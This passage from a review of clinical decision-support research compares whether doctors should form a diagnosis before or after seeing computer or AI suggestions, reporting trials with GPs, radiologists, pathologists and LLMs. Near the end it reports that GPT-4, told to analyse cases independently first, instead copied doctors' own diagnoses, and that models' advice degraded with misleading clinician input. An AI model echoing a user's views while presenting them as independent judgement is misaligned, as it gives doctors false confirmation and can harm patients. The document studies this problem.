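| Alternatives recorded at the end | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

GPs changed their diagnosis twice as often when the list left out the most likely one (18.9% compared with 9.4%), a significant difference. But GPs with no list had changed theirs about as often, in 18.0% of cases. At best, then, removing the diagnosis prevented the list from doing harm, but it did not make GPs more open-minded than they would have been without a list.

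The order of the patients could explain the same pattern. GPs changed their diagnosis in 18.0% and 18.9% of cases when the patient was their first, and in 9.4% when the patient was their second. By the second patient, they may have learned that the further findings never revealed much. In that case, the figures would look like this even if neither list had any effect. The researchers could have ruled this out by randomly assigning GPs in the same sample to one list or the other.

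The published figures offer some evidence against the order explanation. The researchers' comparison left out GPs whose first diagnosis was not the most likely one. In the second experiment, these GPs changed their diagnosis in roughly 12 of 48 cases without a list (25%) and 20 of 57 with one (35%). An order effect should have made them change less often on their second patient too. The pattern is consistent with a list reassuring GPs who already have the most likely diagnosis and prompting the others to reconsider. However, the numbers are small, and the researchers did not report results for the excluded GPs in this way.

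Reassurance is not always harmful, since a GP who keeps a diagnosis of muscle strain after reading several unremarkable findings may well be right. The experiments did not score whether final diagnoses were correct. Reassurance would be harmful in cases like those in the English trial, where the common diagnosis was always wrong. GPs in that trial presumably also found their first idea on many of the lists, but early suggestions still improved their accuracy, so the benefit of the reminders must have outweighed any harm from reassurance.

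This result would also be hard to apply in a clinic. Software can remove a GP's own diagnosis from a list only if the GP enters it first or the software predicts it. The software would have to withhold the most likely disease even from GPs who had not thought of it.

### High certainty went with less searching

GPs' certainty at the start predicted their behaviour much better than the list did. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty was associated with 8% fewer requests for findings, support ratings about half a point higher, and 32% lower odds of a change of diagnosis. A GP who started at 8 out of 10 would ask for about a quarter fewer findings than one who started at 5, and the odds of changing the diagnosis would be about a third as high. More certain GPs also recorded fewer alternatives at the end. Certainty predicted fewer changes of diagnosis in all three experiments.

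Kourtidis and colleagues concluded that reducing GPs' confidence in their first ideas might improve their reasoning and accuracy. The evidence doesn't establish this, because they measured certainty but did not manipulate it. Some GPs may have been more certain because they knew the disease better or because the description fitted it well, and so had less reason to ask questions or change their minds. Some may also tend to choose high ratings on any scale, which could explain part of the link between certainty and support ratings.

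The paper also reports that, in the first experiment, certainty fell less when it started high. The published coefficient appears to have the opposite sign, which would mean that it fell more. This does not affect the finding that more certain GPs changed their diagnosis less often.

The researchers also gave GPs a questionnaire on "actively open-minded thinking", the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view. GPs with higher scores ordered more tests in the first experiment and asked for more findings in the second. But despite collecting more information, they did not change their diagnosis more often or rate the findings as less supportive of it.

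### Accuracy can rise without more doubt

Other experiments suggest that a list can make doctors more accurate without making them doubtful. In the German experiment with medical students, Kämmer and colleagues measured confidence in the final diagnosis on a scale from 10 to 100. It averaged 59 among students without help, 73 when the list contained the correct diagnosis and 68 when it did not. Students ordered about 23 of the 30 available tests with either list and 24 without help, and the tests they chose with a list were no more relevant. Their accuracy still rose when the list contained the correct diagnosis. In the consultations with actors, GPs also became more accurate and slightly more certain with the tool.

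The students and GPs rated their confidence in their final diagnosis, so they may have doubted an earlier idea before settling on a better one. But the students' confidence also rose when the list lacked the correct diagnosis and their accuracy had not improved, so a list may be reassuring even when it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

A simpler explanation for the gain in accuracy is that the list supplies a disease the doctor has not thought of. Kourtidis and colleagues designed their experiments to detect doubt and would have had difficulty detecting this effect. They wrote the opening descriptions to suggest a particular diagnosis, and GPs gave it 79% of the time in the second experiment. The further findings also did not point to a different, correct disease that GPs might have missed.

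### Writing a diagnosis before seeing the list

The experiments also differed from the original trials in the order of work. In the English trial, Kostopoulou and colleagues showed the early group its list before those GPs had recorded anything. In the experiments, GPs followed a clinician-first workflow: they saw the list early in the consultation, but only after they had written a diagnosis and rated their certainty numerically.

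Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that this commitment may have acted as an anchor. A GP who had told the researchers "muscle strain, 7 out of 10" may have been reluctant to give a very different answer a few minutes later. If so, a compromise between the two recommendations, in which GPs note a first thought, see the early list and then start asking questions, might lose much of the list's benefit.

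Experiments suggest that stating a judgement affects how people use what they learn next. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, reanalysed an experiment in which people saw eight numbers in a row. They then either said whether the average was above or below 50, or just pressed the space bar. After eight more numbers, they estimated the average of all 16. People gave the later numbers less weight when they had stated a judgement halfway through. They learned which response to make only after the first eight numbers, so they had probably formed an impression in both cases. The same happened in a similar task with moving dots.

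An experiment on advice suggests instead that holding an opinion matters more than recording it. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Students who first entered their own estimate kept it unchanged more than half the time, and their final answers were off by an average of 76.2 calories. In a second study, students who knew the food but did not enter an estimate first had almost the same average error, 76.0 calories. Students who saw the advice without knowing the food did better in both studies, with an average error of about 66 calories.

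GPs are like the students who knew the food, because anyone who reads about chest pain and a washing machine will think of a strained muscle, whether or not a form asks for a diagnosis. On this evidence, leaving out the written diagnosis would have changed little. But people can improve a calorie estimate by averaging, whereas a GP has to choose between diseases. The two results may also be compatible, since one concerns how people weigh later evidence and the other how they use advice. Writing a diagnosis could make GPs respond less to the patient's later answers but no less to the list.

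The ratings GPs gave during the task may also have affected their reasoning. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, listened to 50 GPs think aloud while rating findings on two possible diagnoses. Half used a single scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other, and half used a separate scale for each. GPs with separate scales said a finding did not support the less favoured diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. They also questioned their favoured diagnosis more often (14% compared with 3%).

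In the second and third experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues, GPs rated every finding only against their first diagnosis. These ratings may have kept drawing their attention back to that diagnosis just after they had read a list of alternatives. However, Nurek and Kostopoulou cite studies in which asking people for ratings during the task did not seem to affect their final choices.

Any anchoring also left room for participants to change their minds. GPs in the first experiment changed their written diagnosis for almost half of their patients after reading findings that allowed for other diseases. The early group in the Canadian experiment also readily added diagnoses to their written lists after using Isabel, although they could do this without giving up the one they favoured.

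### Short tasks, few findings and moderate certainty

Kourtidis and colleagues offer several other explanations for the weak effects, including how much effort GPs made. The first experiment took GPs about ten minutes and earned them a £10 voucher. The English trial took far longer and paid more, and GPs in that trial asked an average of 19 questions. Some GPs in the first experiment described the list as long, distracting or confusing, and it is not clear how carefully the others read it. The shorter lists in the later experiments did not produce the predicted effects either, so length alone is unlikely to be the reason.

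GPs also had few chances to act on a suggestion. In the first experiment they all received the same further findings, and in the other two they could choose from only seven. A GP who saw an unexpected disease on the list might have had no way to ask about it. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* suggests that this could matter, because people who had chosen an option went on to look at more evidence for it, especially if they were confident. This bias disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. If a list helps mainly by changing what GPs ask, they need to be able to ask freely to benefit from it.

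The remaining explanation is that GPs were not certain enough for a list to make much difference. Their initial certainty averaged only about 6 out of 10 in all three experiments, even after the researchers strengthened the opening descriptions. If this explanation is right, the list should have had more effect on GPs who started at 8 or 9. The paper does not report that comparison, but the data are public, so other researchers could make it.

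The limited choice of findings seems a more convincing explanation than the written diagnosis, because it removed a likely way for a list to help. But the experiments differed from the original trials in all these respects at once, so they cannot show which one mattered.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would use the nine patients from the English trial, whose correct diagnoses are known, and let GPs ask whatever they liked. Researchers would randomize whether each GP saw an early list and whether they wrote down a diagnosis beforehand. GPs who did not write one could copy out the patient's complaint instead, so that everyone paused for about as long. Researchers could also limit some randomly chosen GPs to seven findings. They would ask only the GPs who wrote a diagnosis to rate their certainty, because giving a rating also commits a GP to a diagnosis.

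| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Writing a diagnosis anchors GPs | The list helps mainly GPs who did not write one |
| GPs had too few findings to choose from | The list helps mainly GPs who can ask freely, whether or not they wrote a diagnosis |
| GPs were not certain enough | Among GPs who wrote a diagnosis, the list helps mainly those who were very certain of it |

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose an early list raises accuracy by six percentage points when GPs have written nothing, and has no effect when they have written a diagnosis. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,300 GPs, even without the groups limited to seven findings, by the method the English researchers used to plan their trial. That is more than four times as many GPs as they recruited.

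## Evidence that advice seen first can mislead

Writing down a diagnosis may make GPs less receptive to a list of alternatives. Researchers who want clinicians to reason first rely on the same effect, because it should also make clinicians less receptive to wrong advice. Their case is strongest when a computer gives one definite but wrong answer and the clinician already has the evidence to recognize the error.

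### How a recorded judgement might protect

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, describes a recorded judgement as a standard people can compare the advice with, which could help them notice when the advice is wrong. Yan also describes the opposite danger, that people become attached to their recorded judgement and reject correct advice.

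Yan tested for both effects with trainee teachers in China. One group of 80 chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before they saw each AI recommendation, and another 80 saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations were wrong. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke up but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, based on the mistaken assumption that the quiet pupil wasn't engaged.

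When the recommendation was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high among trainees who had judged first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When it was right, their odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13). The second difference could be due to chance, but the interval is also consistent with judging first having lowered the odds of a correct answer.

The participants were trainee teachers choosing from four plans and four reasons, which is very different from doctors making a diagnosis. The experiment also cannot show that the record itself protected the trainees who judged first, because they had thought about each scenario once without the AI and the others never did.

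### How strongly wrong advice influences doctors

Experienced doctors also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

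These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so the harm alone is smaller. The researchers had also taken care to make the system look reliable. Even so, radiologists with long experience misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

Chatbots can mislead doctors in a similar way. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% for their reasoning, compared with 85% for those with error-free advice, even though every doctor in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically.

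Neither experiment varied the order of work, so neither shows that reasoning first would have helped. The same limitation applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far an AI's estimate moved experts from their own. In that study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen.

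In a statistical model of the experts' final answers, their original estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. An expert's final answer would therefore fall almost midway between the two. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when the experts had only ten seconds per image.

Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but giving weight to a second estimate is often sensible. They cite research suggesting that a rational person would move about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though less far, which is better evidence of anchoring.

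The harm was clearer in a practical decision. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29, the expert's estimate moved from the wrong side to the correct one. Some changes in each direction would probably have happened without the AI, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice. The study had no comparison group that made the second set of estimates unaided.

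### Reading X-rays in two orders

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI program estimated how likely each finding was and flagged with a red triangle any that it rated at 60% or more.

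Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer for every finding, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | Provisional reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
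| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Reported findings without a flag for which they wanted a second opinion | 11% | 6% |
| X-rays for which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's answers agreed with the AI less, as the theory predicts. The difference came mostly from minor findings. Of the AI-flagged findings that needed immediate care, radiologists reported 67% when they saw the AI's answers at once and 65% when they read first.

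The evidence that this independence protected them is weak. When the AI was wrong, those who had read first were four points more accurate, but with so few radiologists the difference could easily be chance. The other group's two-point advantage when the AI was right is also uncertain. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, higher than either group.

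What the radiologists did after recording an answer is more revealing. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. By the published accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained, so they would have gained by giving way more often. (The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the truth, and those radiologists often disagreed among themselves.)

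So radiologists who made a provisional reading first mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong, instead of weighing its answers against their own and keeping the better one. Fogliato and colleagues found that they often spent little time on its answers. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. For urgent findings that the radiologist reported and the AI had not flagged, those who read first wanted a second opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for the others.

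The extra step did not add time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but those who read first felt that the AI had slowed them down. They were also less willing to use such a program at work (3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2), though this difference could be due to chance.

Like these radiologists, GPs in the late groups of the online trials rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing the computer's list. Recording an answer first does not always have this effect. In a study cited by Rosbach and colleagues, GPs estimating patients' cancer risk moved, on average, about 54% of the way from their first estimate towards an algorithm's. A GP can choose a value between two percentages, but there is no middle option between "present" and "absent", or between a strained muscle and angina.

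### Doctors who saw a list with the history

Radiologists in these experiments received an answer to a specific question. Two Japanese studies provide evidence on lists of possible diagnoses. Both used AI Monshin, Ubie's program for questioning patients before they see the doctor.

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 hospital doctors 16 written cases. Each case consisted of a real patient's vital signs and the history an AI program had taken from that patient. Half of the doctors also saw the program's ten ranked diagnoses. The researchers chose eight cases in which the list contained the right diagnosis and eight in which it did not. Doctors had two minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if any of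 them was right.

| | History only | History and list |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| List contained the right diagnosis | 72.7% | 84.1% |
| List did not contain it | 38.6% | 30.7% |

Overall, the list made almost no difference (1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.8 points worse to 12.1 better). Accuracy was about 11 points higher with the list when it contained the right diagnosis and 8 points lower when it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they are what one would expect if doctors put some trust in the list. (The published counts for doctors without a list add up to one correct answer fewer than their total, so the gain of 11 points may really be 10.)

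Harada and colleagues also counted two kinds of error among doctors who had the list. In 14 of 88 answers (16%), the doctor left out the right diagnosis even though it was on the list (an omission error). In 26 of 176 answers (15%), the doctor wrote only wrong diagnoses from the list (a commission error).

These percentages do not measure harm caused by the list. Doctors without a list missed the right diagnosis in about 27% of the same cases, compared with 16% for doctors who had one, so doctors did better with the list. Some commission errors would also have happened without it, because a doctor can think of the same wrong diagnosis that the program suggests.

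That kind of coincidence was common. In a follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) compared each diagnosis the doctors wrote with the program's list. The list contained 55% of the diagnoses written by doctors who had never seen it and 70% of those written by doctors who had, so it accounted for about 15 percentage points. Its influence was about as large when it lacked the right diagnosis.

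Both groups wrote almost the same number of diagnoses (490 and 485), so the program's suggestions mostly replaced ideas the doctors would otherwise have written down. A list can do harm in this way even if it persuades no one that a particular diagnosis is right. The list changed lower-ranked diagnoses more than first choices. The share that matched it rose by 10 percentage points for doctors' first choices and by 19 for their third.

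Experience seemed to offer some protection. Doctors in their first two years after graduation made commission errors in 25% of their answers, compared with 9% for fully trained doctors. Most of the newer doctors said they had looked at the list soon after reading the history and then thought of diagnoses, while most of the fully trained doctors said they had worked out their own ideas before checking the list.

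This gives the case for reasoning first only weak support. The more experienced doctors also knew more medicine, which could by itself explain why they made fewer errors, and only three of the newest doctors had the list. Harada and colleagues also saw a drawback in the experienced doctors' habit. They had hoped that if the list was available before the doctor met the patient, the doctor's first idea would not influence its use, but for these doctors it apparently did.

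### The right diagnosis was on half of the lists

An even split between good and bad lists was realistic for this program. Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, reviewed 146 patients who had used it at an outpatient clinic in Nagano and were unexpectedly admitted to hospital within two weeks. The program's ten suggestions included the final diagnosis for 69 of the 138 patients whose diagnosis the researchers could confirm.

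Reviewers judged that the doctor had made a diagnostic error at the first visit for 16 of the 146 patients (11%). In one case, a 76-year-old man had abdominal pain, and his doctor diagnosed acid reflux, which was fourth on the list of suggestions. The patient actually had an inflamed gallbladder, which was not on the list. A 55-year-old man had blood in his stool, and his doctor chose the third suggestion, a gut infection. The correct diagnosis, bleeding from small pouches in the bowel wall, was the first suggestion.

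Doctors made errors with 7% of the patients whose diagnosis was on the list and 16% of those whose diagnosis was not. The difference was not statistically significant, and even a significant difference would be weak evidence that the list helped, because a patient whose illness a program can recognise from 20 answers is probably easier for a doctor to diagnose too. This effect can be large. In the earlier experiment, doctors who never saw a list were right in 73% of the cases for which the program had found the diagnosis and 39% of the others.

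The hospital study had no comparison group without the program. Kawamura and colleagues cite earlier research that found an error rate as high as 21% among patients with unexpected admissions, but in a different setting. The patients in the hospital study were also ill enough to need hospital care, so the program may do better or worse with the milder problems that GPs mostly see.

### A single suggestion in a referral letter

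Doctors received suggested diagnoses long before computers could make them. A GP who refers a patient to hospital often names a suspected disease in the letter, and the hospital doctor reads it before seeing the patient. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, tested whether such suggestions mislead the reader. They wrote six referral letters and sent them to medical interns (students in their clinical years) in Rotterdam. Each intern saw two letters with the right diagnosis, two with a plausible wrong one and two with only the main complaint.

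| Suggestion in the letter | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Right | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 1.42 |

The suggestions had no significant overall effect on the accuracy of the 39 interns in the main analysis. Interns who read a wrong suggestion did slightly better than those who read none, but a rough calculation from the published counts shows that the true difference could be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to 25 better. Results varied widely between the letters. When the patient had a twisted ovary, 50% of interns who read the right suggestion diagnosed it correctly, compared with 17% of those who read no suggestion and 13% of those whose letter suggested appendicitis. When the patient had heart failure, all 12 interns who read no suggestion diagnosed it correctly, compared with only 11 of the 16 whose letter suggested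 it.

Such swings are expected with so few interns per letter, so the experiment doesn't show that wrong suggestions are harmless. But it is evidence that they don't always harm performance as much as they did for the radiologists reading mammograms. Staal and colleagues thought inexperience might have helped their interns, because people who cannot yet recognise a disease at a glance have to work through the evidence. In the Japanese experiment, however, the least experienced doctors were the most easily misled.

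The one significant effect of the suggestions was that interns considered fewer diagnoses when the letter named one, whether or not it was right. A single suggestion can therefore narrow a doctor's thinking, which developers of early lists intend to broaden.

### When an imperfect list still helps

Whether a list helps on average depends on how often it contains the right diagnosis and on what happens when it does not. Call the share of lists with the right diagnosis c. Suppose that accuracy rises by g percentage points with those lists and falls by l points with the rest. The list helps on average when

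c × g > (1 − c) × l

As an illustration, we can set g = 6, the gain in the English trial. We cannot estimate l from that trial because every list in it contained the right diagnosis.

If half of the lists contain the right diagnosis (c = 0.5), then 50 of every 100 patients have a good list, and GPs make three more correct diagnoses among them. The lists therefore help overall only if they lead GPs to make fewer than three additional errors among the other 50 patients, a loss of less than 6 percentage points.

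If 90 of 100 patients' lists contain the correct diagnosis (c = 0.9), GPs make 5.4 more correct diagnoses among those 90 patients. To cancel that gain, the ten lists without it would have to reduce GPs' accuracy by 54 percentage points. GPs in the English control group were right 63% of the time, so their accuracy would have to fall to 9%. It is hard to imagine a list of possibilities doing that much harm.

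Two experiments measured both g and l. One was the Japanese trial, and in the other Kämmer and colleagues gave German medical students a printed list of causes of breathlessness.

| Source of the figures | g | l | Share of lists that must contain the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with equal gain and loss | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Harada and colleagues | 11 | 8 | 41% |
| Kämmer and colleagues | 26 | 6 | 19% |

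On these figures, a program that includes the right diagnosis half the time would help slightly in the Japanese setting and considerably in the German one. But the values of l are very uncertain, and neither experiment clearly showed that a bad list did harm. After adjusting for case difficulty, Kämmer and colleagues estimated the loss from a bad list at 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. Even if the loss were 15 points, their adjusted gain of 23 would offset it when about 40% of lists contained the right diagnosis.

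In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once were two points more accurate than those who read the X-ray first when the AI was right, and four points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences are real, the same calculation shows that seeing the AI's answers first is better on average whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right on about 94% of all findings. An argument for reading the X-ray first would then have to rest on how serious the extra errors are, not on how many there are.

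The formula gives all errors equal weight, although a missed heart attack does far more harm than a needless blood test. It also counts a list as harmful only when the right diagnosis is missing from it, so it leaves out false alarms among the many patients who have a common, harmless condition.

Developers can raise c by making the list longer, since a list of 20 diagnoses will include the right one more often than a list of ten. But GPs cannot keep 20 diagnoses in mind, so a longer list will probably lower g.

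### From a finished image to the start of a consultation

The experiments with images give the clearest evidence that wrong advice misleads, but the advice in them was very different from an early list of diagnoses. A flag on an X-ray means that the program has classified the finding as present, whereas an unranked list of 17 diagnoses means only that each is worth considering.

The X-ray experiment gives some reason to think this difference matters. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once reported 20% of the findings it rated at 55% to 59%, just below the cutoff for a red triangle, and 48% of those it rated at 60% to 65%, which had a triangle. Among radiologists who read the X-rays first, the figures were 25% and 40%, so part of the jump probably came from the findings themselves. The rest suggests that the triangle swayed radiologists more than the percentage beside it did. An early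 list in random order has no comparable marker.

A radiologist's provisional reading is also more informative than a GP's first guess. The radiologist has the whole image, so the reading is a real second opinion to compare with the computer's. A GP who has heard only "chest pain" has little to go on beyond the patient's record and how common each cause is. If that GP writes "muscle strain" and the computer's list also includes it, the agreement is very weak evidence for that diagnosis.

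In one respect, early advice could do more damage in a consultation than in reading an X-ray, because a GP chooses what to ask, whereas the X-ray is the same whatever the radiologist believes. If the list of suggested diseases omits the right one, the GP might spend the appointment asking about the others and never hear the symptom that would have pointed to the right one. Experiments that use finished images or written histories cannot detect this effect.

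The German experiment comes closest to testing it, because students saw an alphabetical list before they chose any tests. Students whose list omitted the right diagnosis did not choose less relevant tests. But the students ordered most of the tests available, so they were likely to come across the important results whatever diagnosis they had in mind, whereas a GP with ten minutes has to be far more selective.

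The same experiment suggests that a broad list does not narrow people's thinking as a single suggestion can. Students with a bad list wrote down an average of 3.9 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.7 for those who were only told to write diagnoses down. The students with the list took longer, at 4 minutes 20 seconds per patient compared with 3 minutes 28 seconds. They also knew that the list might not contain the answer, which a GP who has come to rely on a program could easily forget.

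So the findings about images probably overstate how strongly an early, unranked list would mislead a GP about any one disease. They provide little evidence about the danger of leaving the right diagnosis off the list. To measure that, researchers would have to give practising GPs early lists with and without the right diagnosis and let them question the patient freely, which none of these experiments did.

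An early list can also turn into more definite advice. The TRANSFoRm prototype reordered its list as the GP entered findings, so the ranking at the end of the consultation was based on answers to questions the GP had chosen. A GP who had asked mainly about muscle strain could then find it at the top of the common diagnoses and mistake that for an independent opinion.

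## Trials of who goes first with language models

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a whole case in ordinary words and reply with diagnoses, reasons and suggested tests. It may change its diagnosis if it is given the doctor's, whereas the X-ray program gave the same answers whether or not a radiologist had already recorded a reading. The order of work can therefore affect the quality of the advice as well as how the doctor uses it.

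### Seventy doctors and a customised GPT-4

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, doctor first and model first, with 70 American doctors. The trial followed up *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which had found that access to ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' performance, although the model alone did much better than the doctors using it. Everett and colleagues thought a more structured exchange might help, so they instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion.

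The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, each with a history, examination findings and test results. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The 27 doctors in the advice-first group pasted the case into the model and read its analysis before answering. The 43 doctors in the advice-second group answered using ordinary resources such as Google, pasted the case and their answers into the model, and then revised or kept their answers. The researchers randomised online sessions of up to five doctors, not individual doctors.

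Two doctors marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Four points were for the final diagnosis and next steps, and the other 15 were for plausible diagnoses and sound evidence. A doctor could therefore get the final diagnosis and next steps wrong and still score 79%. The trial's percentages are average marks, not the share of patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly.

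Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the advice first and 82% when they saw it second. The difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could be due to chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The model alone averaged 87%. (The abstract gives 90%, which seems to be the median.)

On the final diagnosis and next steps, the advice-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. The two groups did almost equally well on the rest. This is some evidence for advice first, but it is weaker than the interval suggests, because the researchers' test treated every case as independent although each doctor contributed about four, and because this was one of several secondary comparisons.

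### The doctors' first answers as the baseline

Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, less than with the model's advice in either order. The trial had no separate group that worked without the model, so the 75% is the average score for the first answers from the group that received advice second, before they saw it. Their 6.8-point gain therefore includes any improvement from looking at the case again.

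Doctors who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first answer. A French-led trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to suspect this. It randomly assigned 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. The GPT-5 group answered once before seeing the suggestions, and 25% of those first answers had the right diagnosis in the top three, compared with 37% of answers from the group that never got suggestions. After seeing the suggestions, the GPT-5 group reached 57%, which was 32 points above its own first answers but only 20 above the other group.

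Chance could explain some of the gap between 25% and 37%. The same problem may not have affected Everett and colleagues' trial. Doctors without a model in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial scored a median of 74% on the same cases, so a baseline of 75% does not look unusually low.

### Doctors who had answered first still used the advice

The advice-second group's first answers can also be compared with those they gave after seeing the advice. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%). They fell by two of the four points in only one case, but rose by two or more in 29.

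These doctors were far more willing to change their answers than the GPs in the late groups of the online trials, or the radiologists who had recorded a provisional reading. In the kidney trial, participants also corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had offered the right diagnosis. So doctors who write down a judgement first do not always ignore later advice.

The form of the advice may be part of the reason. GPs in the English trial saw only a list of diseases, while doctors using the customised GPT-4 saw reasons and a critique of each of their own diagnoses. Everett and colleagues also required every doctor to revise or confirm each answer, and doctors could gain marks by adding a sensible test, which is easier than giving up a diagnosis.

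The 8% shows that advice can do harm even when doctors have reasoned first, though some of those one-point falls may reflect inconsistent marking. The trial has no equivalent figure for the advice-first group because those doctors gave no answer before seeing the advice. If the advice led one of them to abandon a correct first thought, the results would not show it.

### The model copied the doctors' diagnoses

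GPT-4 was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. The researcher running the sessions noticed that it did not seem to follow this instruction, so the team checked 29 cases from each group. They counted how often the model's supposedly independent list of five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's.

When the model was given the doctor's three answers, it listed all of them in 48% of cases. To estimate how much agreement would occur without copying, the researchers compared the doctors' answers with the lists the model had written for the advice-first group, based on the case alone. All three answers matched in 3% of those comparisons. For next steps, the figures were 52% when the model had the doctor's answers and 24% when it did not.

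The check was unplanned and used a small sample from only two of the six patients. But the difference was large, and several of the same researchers found it again in a later study. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave doctors' answers from the trial to GPT-4o, a closely related model, and ran each case 20 times. The share of its lists that included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8% without the doctor's answers to 79% with them.

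This kind of copying is hard for a doctor to spot. If a doctor enters three wrong diagnoses and the model returns a list that includes all three, the doctor would reasonably take this as independent confirmation, even though the model has mostly repeated the doctor's own opinion.

The advice-second group committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but the advice it received was also less independent. Either difference could explain the 8.9-point advantage for advice first. A trial could separate their effects by giving both groups the same advice, written from the case alone.

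### What happens when the doctor is wrong

Lopez and colleagues then tested how much a doctor's mistakes would damage a model's advice. They ran 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on eight models, most of them at several settings for how long the model reasons before it answers, which gave 21 configurations. Each configuration worked on every case alone, then with input from an imaginary expert whose list of diagnoses included the right one, then with misleading input. To create the misleading input, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the expert's next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose.

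The models' lists included the right diagnosis an average of 20.4 percentage points more often with expert input and an average of 5.4 points less often with misleading input. The decrease with misleading input was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations.

The gain is worth less to a doctor than the loss, although it looks much larger. It occurred when the right diagnosis was already on the expert's list, so a model could improve its score just by repeating it, and a doctor who has thought of a disease learns little from seeing it again. The loss occurs when the doctor has missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Still, most models kept most of their value as a second opinion. GPT-5 at its fastest setting listed the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time alone and 65.1% of the time after misleading input, so it would still have alerted most of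 these doctors to the diagnosis they had missed.

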